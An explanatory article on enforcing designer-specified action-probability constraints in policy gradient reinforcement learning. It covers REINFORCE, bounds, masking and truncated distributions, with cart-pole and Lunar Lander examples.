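# Building known safe behaviour into policy gradient reinforcement learning as constraints on action probabilities

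## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In a common benchmark, the cart and pole, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right at every time step to keep the pole from falling.

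When a pole balanced on a moving cart leans far to the right, the cart has to go right to keep it up. It is much harder to say what the cart should do when the pole is nearly upright but swinging and the cart is running out of track. Most reinforcement learning algorithms start with no knowledge of either case and learn both by dropping the pole many times. A designer can instead specify the known part in advance, by constraining how likely the agent is to take a certain action in a certain state, and let the agent learn the rest from reward. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani, 2021) does this for the learning method REINFORCE by calculating extra returns after every episode.

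### States, returns and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal S$ is the set of possible states. For the cart and pole, a state is four numbers, the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, here left and right. $P$ gives the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything earlier. $R$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't need to know $P$ or $R$ beforehand, because it samples both by acting.

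An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In the version that Varga and colleagues used, the episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps, and the agent passes if its reward averages 195 over 100 episodes. The return at step $k$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it in an episode of $n$ steps:

$$G(k)=\sum_{\kappa=k+1}^{n}\gamma^{\kappa-k}\,r(\kappa)$$

Many textbooks use one fewer power of $\gamma$, which rescales every return by the same factor. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a push with ten rewarded steps left has a return of about 9.5, and a push with a hundred left has a return of about 62.8. Pushes shortly before a fall therefore get small returns, which are the agent's only evidence in this task about which pushes were bad. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reserves "return" for the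 expected value, whereas in REINFORCE it is a number computed from one finished episode.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. A stochastic policy gives a probability to each action in each state, written $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network. The network takes in the state and puts out one unrestricted score $z_a$ per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

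$$\pi(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A softmax policy gives every action a probability above 0, because exponentials are always positive. The probabilities sum to 1, so none can reach 1. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2.94 gives the higher-scoring action a probability of 0.95, a gap of 4.60 gives 0.99, and only an infinite gap would give exactly 1, although in 32-bit arithmetic the probability already rounds to 1 at a gap of about 17. A softmax policy therefore cannot exactly satisfy "always push right", but it can satisfy "push right with probability at least 0.95".

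### The policy gradient and the REINFORCE update

Training should make the expected return $J(\theta)=\mathbb E_\pi[G]$ as large as possible, where $G$ is the return of a whole episode. A policy gradient method does this by gradient ascent: it estimates the derivative of $J$ with respect to the weights and takes a small step in that direction. The derivative looks hard to get, because $J$ averages over whole episodes and the unknown physics of the cart shapes those episodes. But the probability of an episode is a product of the starting state's probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the action terms in that sum contain $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ for any probability $p$, the physics drops out of the gradient:

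$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[G\sum_k \nabla\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)\Big]$$

This is a form of the policy gradient theorem, which Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, credit to Sutton and colleagues. An action cannot change rewards that came before it, so the gradient can weight each action by the return $G(k)$ that follows it instead of the whole episode's return.

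REINFORCE replaces the expectation with a sample. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the family of algorithms under that name and showed that their weight adjustments lie along the gradient of expected reward, for immediate rewards and for certain limited kinds of delayed reward. The agent plays one episode with its current policy, the algorithm computes $G(k)$ for every step, and then the weights change by

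$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_{k}G(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each action that the agent took becomes more likely in proportion to its return, or less likely if the return was negative. A strict derivation for discounted rewards also multiplies each term by a power of $\gamma$ that shrinks along the episode; Varga and colleagues leave that factor out, as many implementations do.

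This example works through one update in a single state. The weights are the two scores themselves, and both start at 0, so left and right each have probability 0.5. The agent pushes right and gets a return of 10. The derivative of $\log\pi(\text{right})$ is $1-0.5=0.5$ with respect to the right score and $-0.5$ with respect to the left score. With $\alpha=0.01$, the right score rises by $0.01\times10\times0.5=0.05$ and the left score falls by 0.05, so the gap between them becomes 0.1. The probability of pushing right is now $1/(1+e^{-0.1})\approx0.525$.

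Now suppose that the probability of pushing right is already 0.95. The same push with the same return raises it only to about 0.9505. The agent pushes left one time in twenty, and if the pole stays up long enough for that push to have a return of 10 as well, the update lowers the probability of right to about 0.940. When both pushes earn equal returns, the frequent small rises and the rare larger drops roughly cancel over many episodes, but they do not cancel within a single episode. Nothing in the update protects a probability that the designer knows to be right. In a real network, all states also share the same weights, so an update at one state changes the policy at others.

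### Three requirements that go by the name "safe"

The most common requirement is a limit on expected cost. The designer adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ to the reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a threshold $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_r^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{h}\,c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le\xi$$

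Here $h$ counts the steps up to the last step $H$, and reward and cost may have different discount factors. A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process in the standard sense. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to the two sums having the same form, which lets an algorithm combine cost with reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and otherwise work as before. Varga and colleagues describe constrained Markov decision processes more loosely, as ones with forbidden actions in certain states. The standard constraint limits the total cost averaged over episodes and does not forbid actions in particular states.

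Other researchers limit which states the agent reaches. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) use the concept of error states, in which the episode ends with damage. They adopt an earlier definition of risk as the probability that a policy leads to such a state. For the cart and pole, the obvious error state is a fallen pole.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a cost function for which a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state. Suppose that this probability may be at most $\delta$ during an episode of $T+1$ steps. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$, and each step in a safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the total cost equals the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the expected total is at most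 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, so the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, a small violation can remain, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The converse does not hold, because a policy can respect the limit on probability and still break the limit on cost. For example, let $\delta=0.05$ and suppose that a policy enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a hundred, then stays there for twenty steps. Its probability of entering is 0.01, which is within the limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2, which is not.

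The rule about the leaning pole is different because it prescribes the action probabilities in a given state. When the pole is at this angle, the agent must push right with probability at least 0.95, regardless of how often it reaches that state or what happens afterwards. None of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues set out has this form. The closest are those that *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes as instantaneous constraints, which apply to actions, states or costs at each time step. In their strictest version, the cost must stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. If a designer set the cost of pushing left above that threshold, the constraint would ban the push outright. A softmax policy cannot satisfy such a ban in a state it sometimes visits, because it gives every action a nonzero probability.

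A policy can stay within a cost limit and still violate the designer's prescription. Suppose the designer wants the agent to push right with probability at least 0.95 in a state $s^*$, where the pole leans far to the right. Each left push in $s^*$ has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected undiscounted cost is 0.1 per episode. If the agent passes through $s^*$ once in every ten episodes and then pushes left with probability 0.9, the expected cost is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, which is within the limit, but the probability of pushing right in $s^*$ is only 0.1.

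A policy can also obey the prescription and still exceed the cost limit. If it pushes right with probability 0.95 in $s^*$, it obeys the prescription, but if it passes through $s^*$ forty times per episode, its expected cost is $40\times0.05=2$, twenty times the budget. The limit applies to the expected number of visits to $s^*$ multiplied by the probability of a wrong action there, so a policy can satisfy it by keeping either one small.

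A prescription's guarantee is correspondingly narrow. If the prescribed probability of the correct push is 0.95, the agent still makes the wrong push once in twenty visits on average, and it may fail for reasons the designer never considered. A prescription can also be wrong. Varga and colleagues prescribed arbitrary probabilities in four small regions of the cart-pole's state space to demonstrate their method, and they note that the resulting policy is bad at balancing the pole. They say that safety depends on choosing the constraints carefully and on whether the optimisation succeeds in enforcing them.

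### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

The three requirements don't specify when they have to hold. For Papini and colleagues, this depends on where the agent learns. If it trains in a simulator, only the final policy has to be safe, and the difficulty is keeping it safe on the real machine. If no reliable simulator exists and the agent has to learn on the machine itself, every intermediate policy must be safe too. This is much more demanding because the agent necessarily passes through worse policies before it finds a good one, and because the performance of most algorithms fluctuates during training. Papini and colleagues choose the step size and the number of episodes per update so that, with high probability, no new policy performs worse than the one before it. This protects the agent only if the first policy was safe and the reward fully reflects the danger.

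*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses a stricter class of problems, in which the constraints must hold with probability 1 even during training. Its motivating examples are planetary exploration and healthcare.

Whether constraints on action probabilities keep an agent safe during training depends on how the algorithm enforces them. The network of Varga and colleagues starts from random weights, which for the cart and pole means roughly equal probabilities of left and right in every state. The agent plays its first episode with that policy, and the constraints take effect only in the update that follows, so the method can shorten the unsafe period but cannot remove it. On a physical cart, the pole might fall a few times, which is tolerable. For a helicopter, the designer would need a safe starting policy or a guard on the actions themselves.

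### Where the idea came from

The idea of a program that learns from outside advice is older than policy gradients. García and Fernández's survey traces it to John McCarthy in 1959. The later examples in the survey include a system by Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in which a human watched the agent and supplied an action when necessary, and one by Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in which a teacher could interrupt learning and type in if-then rules. *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, by Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), presents a method that lets the user recommend one action over another throughout a set of states without stating what an action is worth. Such advice is similar to the rule for the leaning pole, but it ranks the actions without setting their probabilities.

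The survey argues for using external knowledge because an agent exploring at random has to visit a disastrous state before it can learn to avoid it, so an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid every disaster. It divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises, such as constrained optimisation, and methods that change how it explores, such as the use of external knowledge. Varga and colleagues place their algorithm under "constrained optimization with external knowledge", which combines an approach from each group.

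## Writing the known behaviour down as constraints

The rule "when the pole leans right, push right" is too vague for an algorithm to enforce as a constraint. It doesn't specify how far the pole has to lean, how fast it is turning, whether the cart's position matters or how often the agent may deviate. The designer has to decide what evidence supports the rule, then choose the states it covers, the action and its probability.

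### Where the knowledge comes from

Physical limits are the most dependable source of constraints. Varga and colleagues give the example of a robot arm at its end position, where pushing harder in the same direction is pointless. Engineers usually know such limits before training starts. But a limit tends to rule out one action without showing which of the others is best.

An existing controller can give more detail about safe behaviour. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) turn hand-made rules or a working controller into a stochastic policy that explores only within a safe set of states. They note that a person can list the unsafe actions for each state in a small environment, but that this is impractical in a complex one, where they instead train a neural network to imitate the controller. A designer can also take single constraints from a controller by running it, picking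 states where its choice is clearly right and writing down the action. Some test tasks come with a simple controller. One is Lunar Lander, in which the agent uses engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The *Lunar Lander* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of standard tasks, gives the command that runs its controller.

Lim and colleagues also learn a starting policy from recorded data that contain no visits to unsafe states. Such data are weaker evidence for a constraint. They show that a recorded push was safe on that occasion, but not whether other pushes would have been unsafe, so a bound of 0.95 on the recorded action would rule out alternatives without evidence against them. Their starting policy doesn't have to be close to optimal, because the agent improves on it later. But a prescribed probability stays in force, so mediocre advice keeps reducing the agent's reward.

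The remaining sources of constraints are expert intuition and observed failures, and Varga and colleagues used both. To turn a failure into a constraint, the designer has to trace back from the crash to a state where the agent could still have recovered.

### Choosing the states: two published sets

Varga and colleagues constrain 18 states in the cart and pole task, which the software calls Cartpole. In nine of them, the pole leans right by 0.25 radians and is turning further right with an angular velocity of 0.05. The other nine are the same except that the pole leans and turns left. In each set, the cart is stationary, at positions from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The probability of pushing left must be at most 0.05 when the pole leans right and at least 0.95 when it leans left.

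Row 10 of the table, with the cart at −2 and the pole leaning left, has "at most 0.95" where the eight rows below it have "at least 0.95". This looks like a misprint, and it appears in both the first and the revised version of the paper. Taken literally, the row would allow the agent to push right every time in a state where the neighbouring rows require it to push left. Anyone repeating the experiment should reverse the inequality or at least report which one they used.

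The choice of 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees, is also odd because, according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, an episode ends when the pole passes 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees. Unless Varga and colleagues changed that limit, which they don't mention, the agent never acts in any of the 18 constrained states, and the constraints work only because the network gives similar outputs for similar states. As a rough illustration, suppose that the gap between the two scores changes linearly from one constrained lean to the opposite one, with the angular velocity changing in proportion, and that both bounds hold exactly. The probability of pushing right would then be 0.95 at 0.25 radians, about 0.92 at the 12-degree limit and about 0.76 at 0.1 radians. A real network won't be exactly linear, so the designer should check the probabilities at leans that the agent does reach.

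The Lunar Lander set has 11 states, each with a lower bound of 0.95 on one of four actions:

| Rows | State | Prescribed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the pad, upright and not moving vertically, leg contact | Do nothing |
| 2–5 | Upright above the pad at heights 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with vertical velocities −1, −0.75, −0.5 and −0.5 | Fire main engine |
| 6, 8 | Heights 1 and 0.5, tilted by −0.25 | Fire left engine |
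| 7, 9 | Heights 1 and 0.5, tilted by 0.25 | Fire right engine |
| 10 | Horizontal position 0.3, height 1.3, vertical velocity 0.1 | Fire left engine |
| 11 | Horizontal position −0.3, height 1.3, vertical velocity −0.1 | Fire right engine |

A person could state most of these rules without any training data: brake when falling fast, straighten up when tilted, switch off after landing. The last two rows are less clear, because the table lists ±0.1 as vertical velocity while the paper's text refers to horizontal velocity. Horizontal velocity makes more sense, because the signs would then describe a lander drifting further from the pad on either side. The table also leaves out two of the eight state variables, horizontal velocity and angular velocity. Anyone who uses the set has to supply values for them, since the network needs all eight to calculate a probability.

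### Choosing the action

With two actions, "left at most 0.05" and "right at least 0.95" are the same constraint, because the probabilities sum to 1. With four actions, upper and lower bounds have very different effects. A lower bound of 0.95 on the main engine leaves at most 0.05 for the other three actions combined. An upper bound of 0.05 on the main engine leaves at least 0.95 for the other three, and the agent can learn from reward how to divide it.

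The choice between an upper and a lower bound should depend on what the designer knows. If the designer knows only that an action is pointless or dangerous, as with the robot arm at its end position, an upper bound on that action's probability expresses exactly this. A lower bound on one of the alternatives would require a minimum probability for that alternative, which the arm's physical limit doesn't justify.

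### Equalities, bounds and regions

Varga and colleagues allow three forms of constraint. An equality constraint fixes the probability of an action $a_i$ in a state $s_i$ at a value $c_i$:

$$\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)=c_i$$

An inequality constraint sets a minimum instead:

$$\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)\ge c_i$$

A regional constraint applies the minimum throughout a part of the state space. A function $f$ maps a parameter $t$ to states, and the bound must hold for all of them:

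$$\pi(a\mid f(t),\theta)\ge c\quad\text{for all } t\in[t_{\min},t_{\max}]$$

An upper bound can be written as a lower bound, because an action has probability at most $c$ exactly when all the other actions have total probability at least $1-c$.

An equality constraint fits when the designer wants a particular amount of randomness. For example, if the pole stands exactly upright and at rest in the middle of the track, symmetry is a reason to prescribe 0.5 for each push. An equality fits badly when the designer knows which action is right. With two actions, an equality at 0.95 fixes the whole policy in that state, including a 0.05 probability of the wrong push. If the agent learns from reward to push right with probability 0.99, the constraint pulls it back to 0.95. A lower bound of 0.95 would allow 0.99 and interfere only when the probability would otherwise fall below 0.95. For rules like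 that of the leaning pole, a lower bound is the better default.

De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, use a slightly more general form, with a lower and an upper bound for every action in a state:

$$\pi_L(a\mid s)\le\pi(a\mid s)\le\pi_U(a\mid s)$$

Setting both bounds to the same value gives an equality constraint. Bounds of 0.6 and 0.9 would make the agent favour an action but leave at least a 10% chance of it trying something else on each visit. This is useful when the designer is fairly sure of the rule but not certain.

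A regional constraint suits a rule with a threshold, such as "push right whenever the pole leans past a certain angle". The revised paper includes a regional set for Cartpole, with three regions for each direction of lean. The regions cover cart positions from −2.5 to 2.5 with the cart at rest. Their inner edges slant, so the rule starts at a smaller lean when the pole is already falling. On the right side, it starts at a lean of 0.2 radians if the pole is swinging back at a speed of 0.4, and at 0.1 radians if it is falling further at the same speed. The right-side regions include many states that the agent visits. On the left side, the corresponding leans are 0.3 and 0.2 radians, so only a small part of those regions lies within the 12-degree limit.

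A region contains infinitely many states, so a program has to work with a finite selection of them, as a later section explains. Varga and colleagues argue that a grid of single states is enough, because a smooth policy has similar action probabilities close to a constrained state. Whether a grid is fine enough depends on how steep the policy is, and a steeper policy would need a finer grid. On the straight line described above, the gap between the scores changes by about 11.8 per radian. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90 when the gap shrinks by 0.75, which takes about 0.06 radians.

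### What a bound means over a whole episode

The agent draws a new action at every visit, so even if the prescribed action has a probability of 0.95, a deviation is likely over many visits. If the prescribed action has probability $p$ at each visit, the probability of $n$ visits without a deviation is $p^n$.

| Probability per visit | No deviation in 20 visits | No deviation in 200 visits |
|---|---|---|
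| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

For a lower bound, these are the worst cases it permits. To have a 0.99 probability of getting through 200 visits without deviating, the agent would need about a 0.99995 probability of not deviating at each visit.

Whether this matters depends on what a single deviation does. If the next right push can undo a wrong one, the danger is several wrong pushes in a row. At 0.95, the probability of three in a row starting from any given visit is 0.000125, and the probability of such a run anywhere in 200 consecutive visits is at most about 0.025. If one wrong action can wreck the machine, 0.95 is far too low. But a probability of 0.999 requires a score gap of 6.91, more than twice the gap for 0.95, and the agent then tries the other action only about once in a thousand visits, so it learns almost nothing about that action.

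Compounding can also make a mild bound strict. De Cooman and Suykens test their method on a grid in which the agent has to walk past a cliff. They require the agent to move down with probability at least 0.5 in the top row, except at its two ends. One downward move takes the agent out of the row, so the probability of staying there for five moves is at most $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. The bound therefore nearly rules out the top row as a route, even though it leaves up to half the probability at each step for other moves.

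### How fast the list grows

The Cartpole set stays small because it varies only the cart's position and the direction of the lean. A grid over the whole state space grows much faster as variables are added. With five points per variable, it has $5^4=625$ states for Cartpole's four variables and $5^8=390{,}625$ for eight. Lunar Lander has eight variables, but two of them only record whether a leg touches the ground, so its grid has $5^6\times2^2=62{,}500$ states.

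For most of these states, the designer has no rule to write down. Adding constraints also increases the computation. Varga and colleagues solve for one extra return per constraint, and the time for this step grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so going from 18 to 625 multiplies it by about 42,000. They expect numerical errors to become a problem before computing time does. They recommend their method for controlled physical systems in which an engineer can identify the unsafe states and specify the countermeasure.

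The practical alternative to a full grid is a short list of states where the rule is clear and a mistake has serious consequences. The 11 Lunar Lander states form such a list, with large gaps. They include an upright lander that is falling fast and a tilted lander that isn't falling, but no tilted lander that is falling fast. In that state, the action probabilities depend on how the network generalises from the neighbouring constraints and on what the agent learns from reward.

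### Conflicting constraints

If the designer filled that gap by applying both rules, the main engine and one side engine would each need a probability of at least 0.95. These lower bounds add up to 1.9, so no policy can satisfy both. De Cooman and Suykens give the general condition that, in every state, the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Lower bounds of 0.45 on each of these two engines would meet this condition and leave 0.1 for the other two actions.

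When no policy can satisfy the bounds, the reward changes that De Cooman and Suykens use to enforce them grow without limit. In the method of Varga and colleagues, the optimisation can fail to find a solution. They suggest adding slack variables, which let the policy violate a bound in return for a penalty. The optimisation then finds a compromise, but the designer has to check the size of each violation because the bounds are no longer strict.

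The sum test is enough for a table that stores each state's probabilities separately, as long as no lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Limits on how often the agent visits a state are harder to check. De Cooman and Suykens point out that such limits can pass a similar sum test and still be impossible to meet because of the environment's dynamics. In their pendulum experiment, they tried to keep the agent out of one quarter of the circle, but it still spent some time there because episodes could start in that quarter.

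Two constraints that are each feasible can also conflict if they prescribe opposite actions in nearby states, because the neural network uses the same weights for both. Moving the Cartpole constraints from ±0.25 to ±0.05 radians would require the same change in probability over a fifth of the distance. Varga and colleagues saw a mild form of this conflict in their demonstration with four small regions with alternating prescriptions. The point at which the policy was furthest from its bound stayed in about the same part of a region from episode to episode, which they attribute to the other three regions.

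### Mistaken constraints

A mistaken constraint can go unnoticed because the policy satisfies it perfectly, whereas a conflict usually shows up as a failed computation or a missed bound. Suppose that in some state pushing right leads to an average return of 10 and pushing left to 50, and that the designer has required the policy to push right with probability at least 0.95. The best average return the agent can reach there is $0.95\times10+0.05\times50=12$. More training doesn't help, because whenever the reward moves the policy towards pushing left, the algorithm adds a return that moves it back.

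A rule can also be right in most states but wrong in a few. One Cartpole constraint requires the agent to push right when the pole leans right and the cart is at position 2. The episode ends at 2.4, so the push that might keep the pole up also moves the cart towards the end of the track. Pushing right may still be the best choice, but the designer has made that choice before training, and the constraint also affects the agent's behaviour in similar states through the network.

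Varga and colleagues found that their method learned about ten times faster than an unconstrained one on Lunar Lander but ended with a slightly lower average score. They think choosing the states more carefully could close the gap.

When the designer is unsure, advice that fades is easier to correct than a fixed bound. De Cooman and Suykens also gave their agent on the grid a teacher policy that keeps as far from the cliff as possible, and they reduced the teacher's weight during training. The agent copied the teacher at first and later found the shorter path near the edge. The requirement to move down in the top row did not fade, and its influence grew as the teacher's declined.

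## Fixing the action probabilities directly

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to change the agent's action probabilities directly, regardless of the network's output. The agent then obeys the constraint from the first step of the first episode. However, the update after the episode has to account for this change, or it can train the network in the wrong direction.

### Masking forbidden actions

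A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to 0 and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the designer forbids the first, the other two sum to 0.5, so their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. Programs usually apply the mask by replacing the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number before the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives $-10^8$ as an example.

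The update must use the log-probability of the masked policy $\pi'$, because that is the policy that chose the action. If $C(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$, then for any allowed action

$$\log\pi'(a\mid s)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\sum_{b\in C(s)}\pi(b\mid s)$$

If the agent takes the second action, the derivatives of this expression with respect to the three scores are 0, 0.4 and −0.4, so the forbidden action's score doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón prove that such updates follow the policy gradient of the masked policy. They argue that the policy gradient theorem applies directly because the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

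An easy mistake is to sample from the masked policy but differentiate the network's unmasked log-probability. For the second action, this gives derivatives of −0.5, 0.7 and −0.2. If both allowed actions earn the same positive return, the update should favour neither. The average update is zero with the masked log-probability, but with the unmasked one it is proportional to −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the second action's score rises faster than the third's merely because the second action was already more likely. This drift continues until the forbidden action's unmasked probability is close to 0. If the returns are negative, the signs flip and the update raises the forbidden action's score.

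Huang and Ontañón call this variant naive masking because, as *Gym-$\mu$RTS* (2021) explains, the policy that acts is no longer the policy that the update trains. They compared the two variants in μRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent had to harvest resources. Over four random seeds, correct masking earned an average return of 40 on every map from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. Naive masking earned 38.5 on the largest map and needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task there, against 18% for correct masking. On the smallest map, naive masking earned 59.6, more than correct masking. Agents without a mask, whether or not they were penalised for invalid actions, never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps.

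The mistake can do more damage when there are too many actions to check one by one. In *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023) let an agent assign emergency resources to the districts of a simulated city. There are up to 1,000 possible allocations, and a program can check whether each one is valid. The agent draws a batch of allocations from its policy, rejects the invalid ones and carries out one of the rest. Rejection produces the same probabilities as a mask, so the gradient needs the same correction, which Chen and colleagues estimate from the batch. They check 64 allocations per step instead of the 1,000 that a full mask would require. When they left out the correction, the number of valid allocations per batch fell rapidly, and the program could crash when none remained.

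### What the network learns behind a mask

The forbidden action's score has a derivative of zero, so the network learns nothing about that action in that state. The cart and pole has only two actions, so if a mask removes the left push, the right push has probability 1 and log-probability 0 whatever the weights are. The step then contributes nothing to the update, and the network learns nothing at all in that state.

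Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask and then tested them without it. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agent selected an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps.

A designer who uses a mask therefore needs the rule at run time. A rule about the pole's angle is easy to apply because the program can read the angle. It is harder when validity depends on something that the agent sees only indirectly, such as an object in a camera image. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to the network, which learns to predict the valid actions from the observation. The true mask restricts the agent's actions during training, and the predicted mask replaces it afterwards. This lowered the score by about 2%,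 from 43.9 to 43.2. But a predicted mask can be wrong, so it no longer guarantees that the agent will take only valid actions.

Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why training with no mask can spoil an action in states that the agent has not reached yet. In their example, the agent walks along a corridor towards a staircase. "Descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so the updates lower its score there, and because the states share weights, its score falls at the staircase too. For scores that are linear in a set of features, they prove that the probability of descending at the staircase after $T$ updates is at most

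$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the accumulated downward pressure from the updates. With ten actions and $K_T=5$, the bound is below 0.0007. It holds if "descend" is always worse than some valid action in the corridor and if the features of the staircase overlap with those of the corridor. In the deep networks that they measured, the features had correlations between 0.4 and 0.8, so some overlap is the normal case. A correct mask prevents the damage, because it gives "descend" a derivative of zero throughout the corridor. Naive masking brings it back whenever returns are positive.

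### Handing control to a known controller

If the designer has a reliable controller for some region, that controller can take over there completely. García and Fernández use such an override in their algorithm PI-SRL. The agent keeps a memory of states it has experienced, each with an action. If the current state is close enough to a stored one, the agent takes the stored action, with a little random noise to discover improvements. Otherwise, a risk function jumps from 0 to 1 and a predefined safe controller acts until the agent is close to a stored state again. The override therefore applies in unfamiliar states rather than in a fixed region such as a range of pole angles.

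PI-SRL uses stored cases instead of a policy network, but the effect of an override on REINFORCE follows from the derivation of the policy gradient. The controller's action probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, as the physics of the cart does, and the correct update leaves out the steps at which the controller acted. Rewards from those steps still count in the returns of earlier actions, so the network can learn to steer into the region if the controller does well there.

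If a program doesn't leave these steps out, it treats the controller's actions as the network's own. When returns are positive, the update trains the network to imitate the controller, which may look useful, but when they are negative, it trains the network to avoid the controller's actions. With the correct update, the network learns nothing inside the region, so the controller must stay in place after training.

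### Truncated distributions for continuous actions

Many machines take a force or a torque from a continuous range. The network then usually puts out the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its action from that. The continuous counterpart of a mask cuts the density to zero outside the allowed range and scales up the rest. For an allowed interval $[l,u]$,

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{Z},\qquad Z=F(u)-F(l)$$

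where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function, so $Z$ is the probability that an untruncated draw would have been allowed. The log-probability is $\log\pi-\log Z$. Since $Z$ depends on the mean and spread, the update has to include its gradient.

Ignoring the truncation can move the mean in the wrong direction. Suppose the network outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the allowed interval is from 1 to 2. Then $Z\approx0.136$, and the average allowed action is about 1.38. The agent draws 1.2 and gets a positive return. The derivative of the untruncated log-probability with respect to the mean is 1.2, so the naive update raises the mean. The correct derivative is $1.2-1.38=-0.18$, so the correct update lowers the mean, which makes 1.2 more likely because it is below the average allowed action.

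Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff tested how much this correction matters in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2026). $Z$ has no simple formula when there are several action dimensions and the allowed set has slanted sides, so they approximated the set by a box, for which $Z$ is a product of one-dimensional terms. A box inside the set makes $Z$ too small and a box around it makes $Z$ too large, so they also tried a weighted average of the two estimates, giving the outer box a weight of $1/2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. The average had the lowest median error for every number of dimensions from two to six, on 1,000 random cases each.

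They then trained agents in simulation to reach a goal past obstacles, in two dimensions and in three, and to stabilise a quadrotor. They ran two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, ten times each, and computed the safe actions from the known dynamics. They report the returns as learning curves. In both obstacle tasks, agents that used the untruncated values struggled or failed to learn. On the quadrotor, the exact formula for intervals was the best method with PPO and one of the two best with SAC, while its untruncated counterpart failed with both.

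With PPO on the quadrotor and slanted sets, the untruncated values did slightly better than the approximations. The outer box often led to the highest returns, although it was the least accurate approximation in three or more dimensions. Stolz and colleagues suspect that very small values of $Z$ cause numerical instability, which the outer box reduces by overestimating $Z$. The corrected agents also use both the entropy (a measure of randomness) and the log-probability of the truncated distribution, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, the interval results are a strong reason to use the exact formula wherever one exists.

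### Projection and zero gradients

Projection lets the network propose any action and carries out the nearest allowed one. Stolz and colleagues describe it as the most common way to handle action constraints, but they note that several proposals can lead to the same action, which can make the gradient zero.

Suppose the allowed forces run from −1 to 1. Proposals of 1.5 and 1.8 are both projected to 1, so a small change to either has no effect on what happens afterwards. An algorithm that differentiates the estimated return through the executed action therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero. REINFORCE can treat the projection as part of the environment and differentiate the log-probability of the proposal, so its individual updates are not zero. But if nearly every proposal is above 1, the returns do not depend on which one the agent drew, so the updates cancel on average and the network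 gets only noise.

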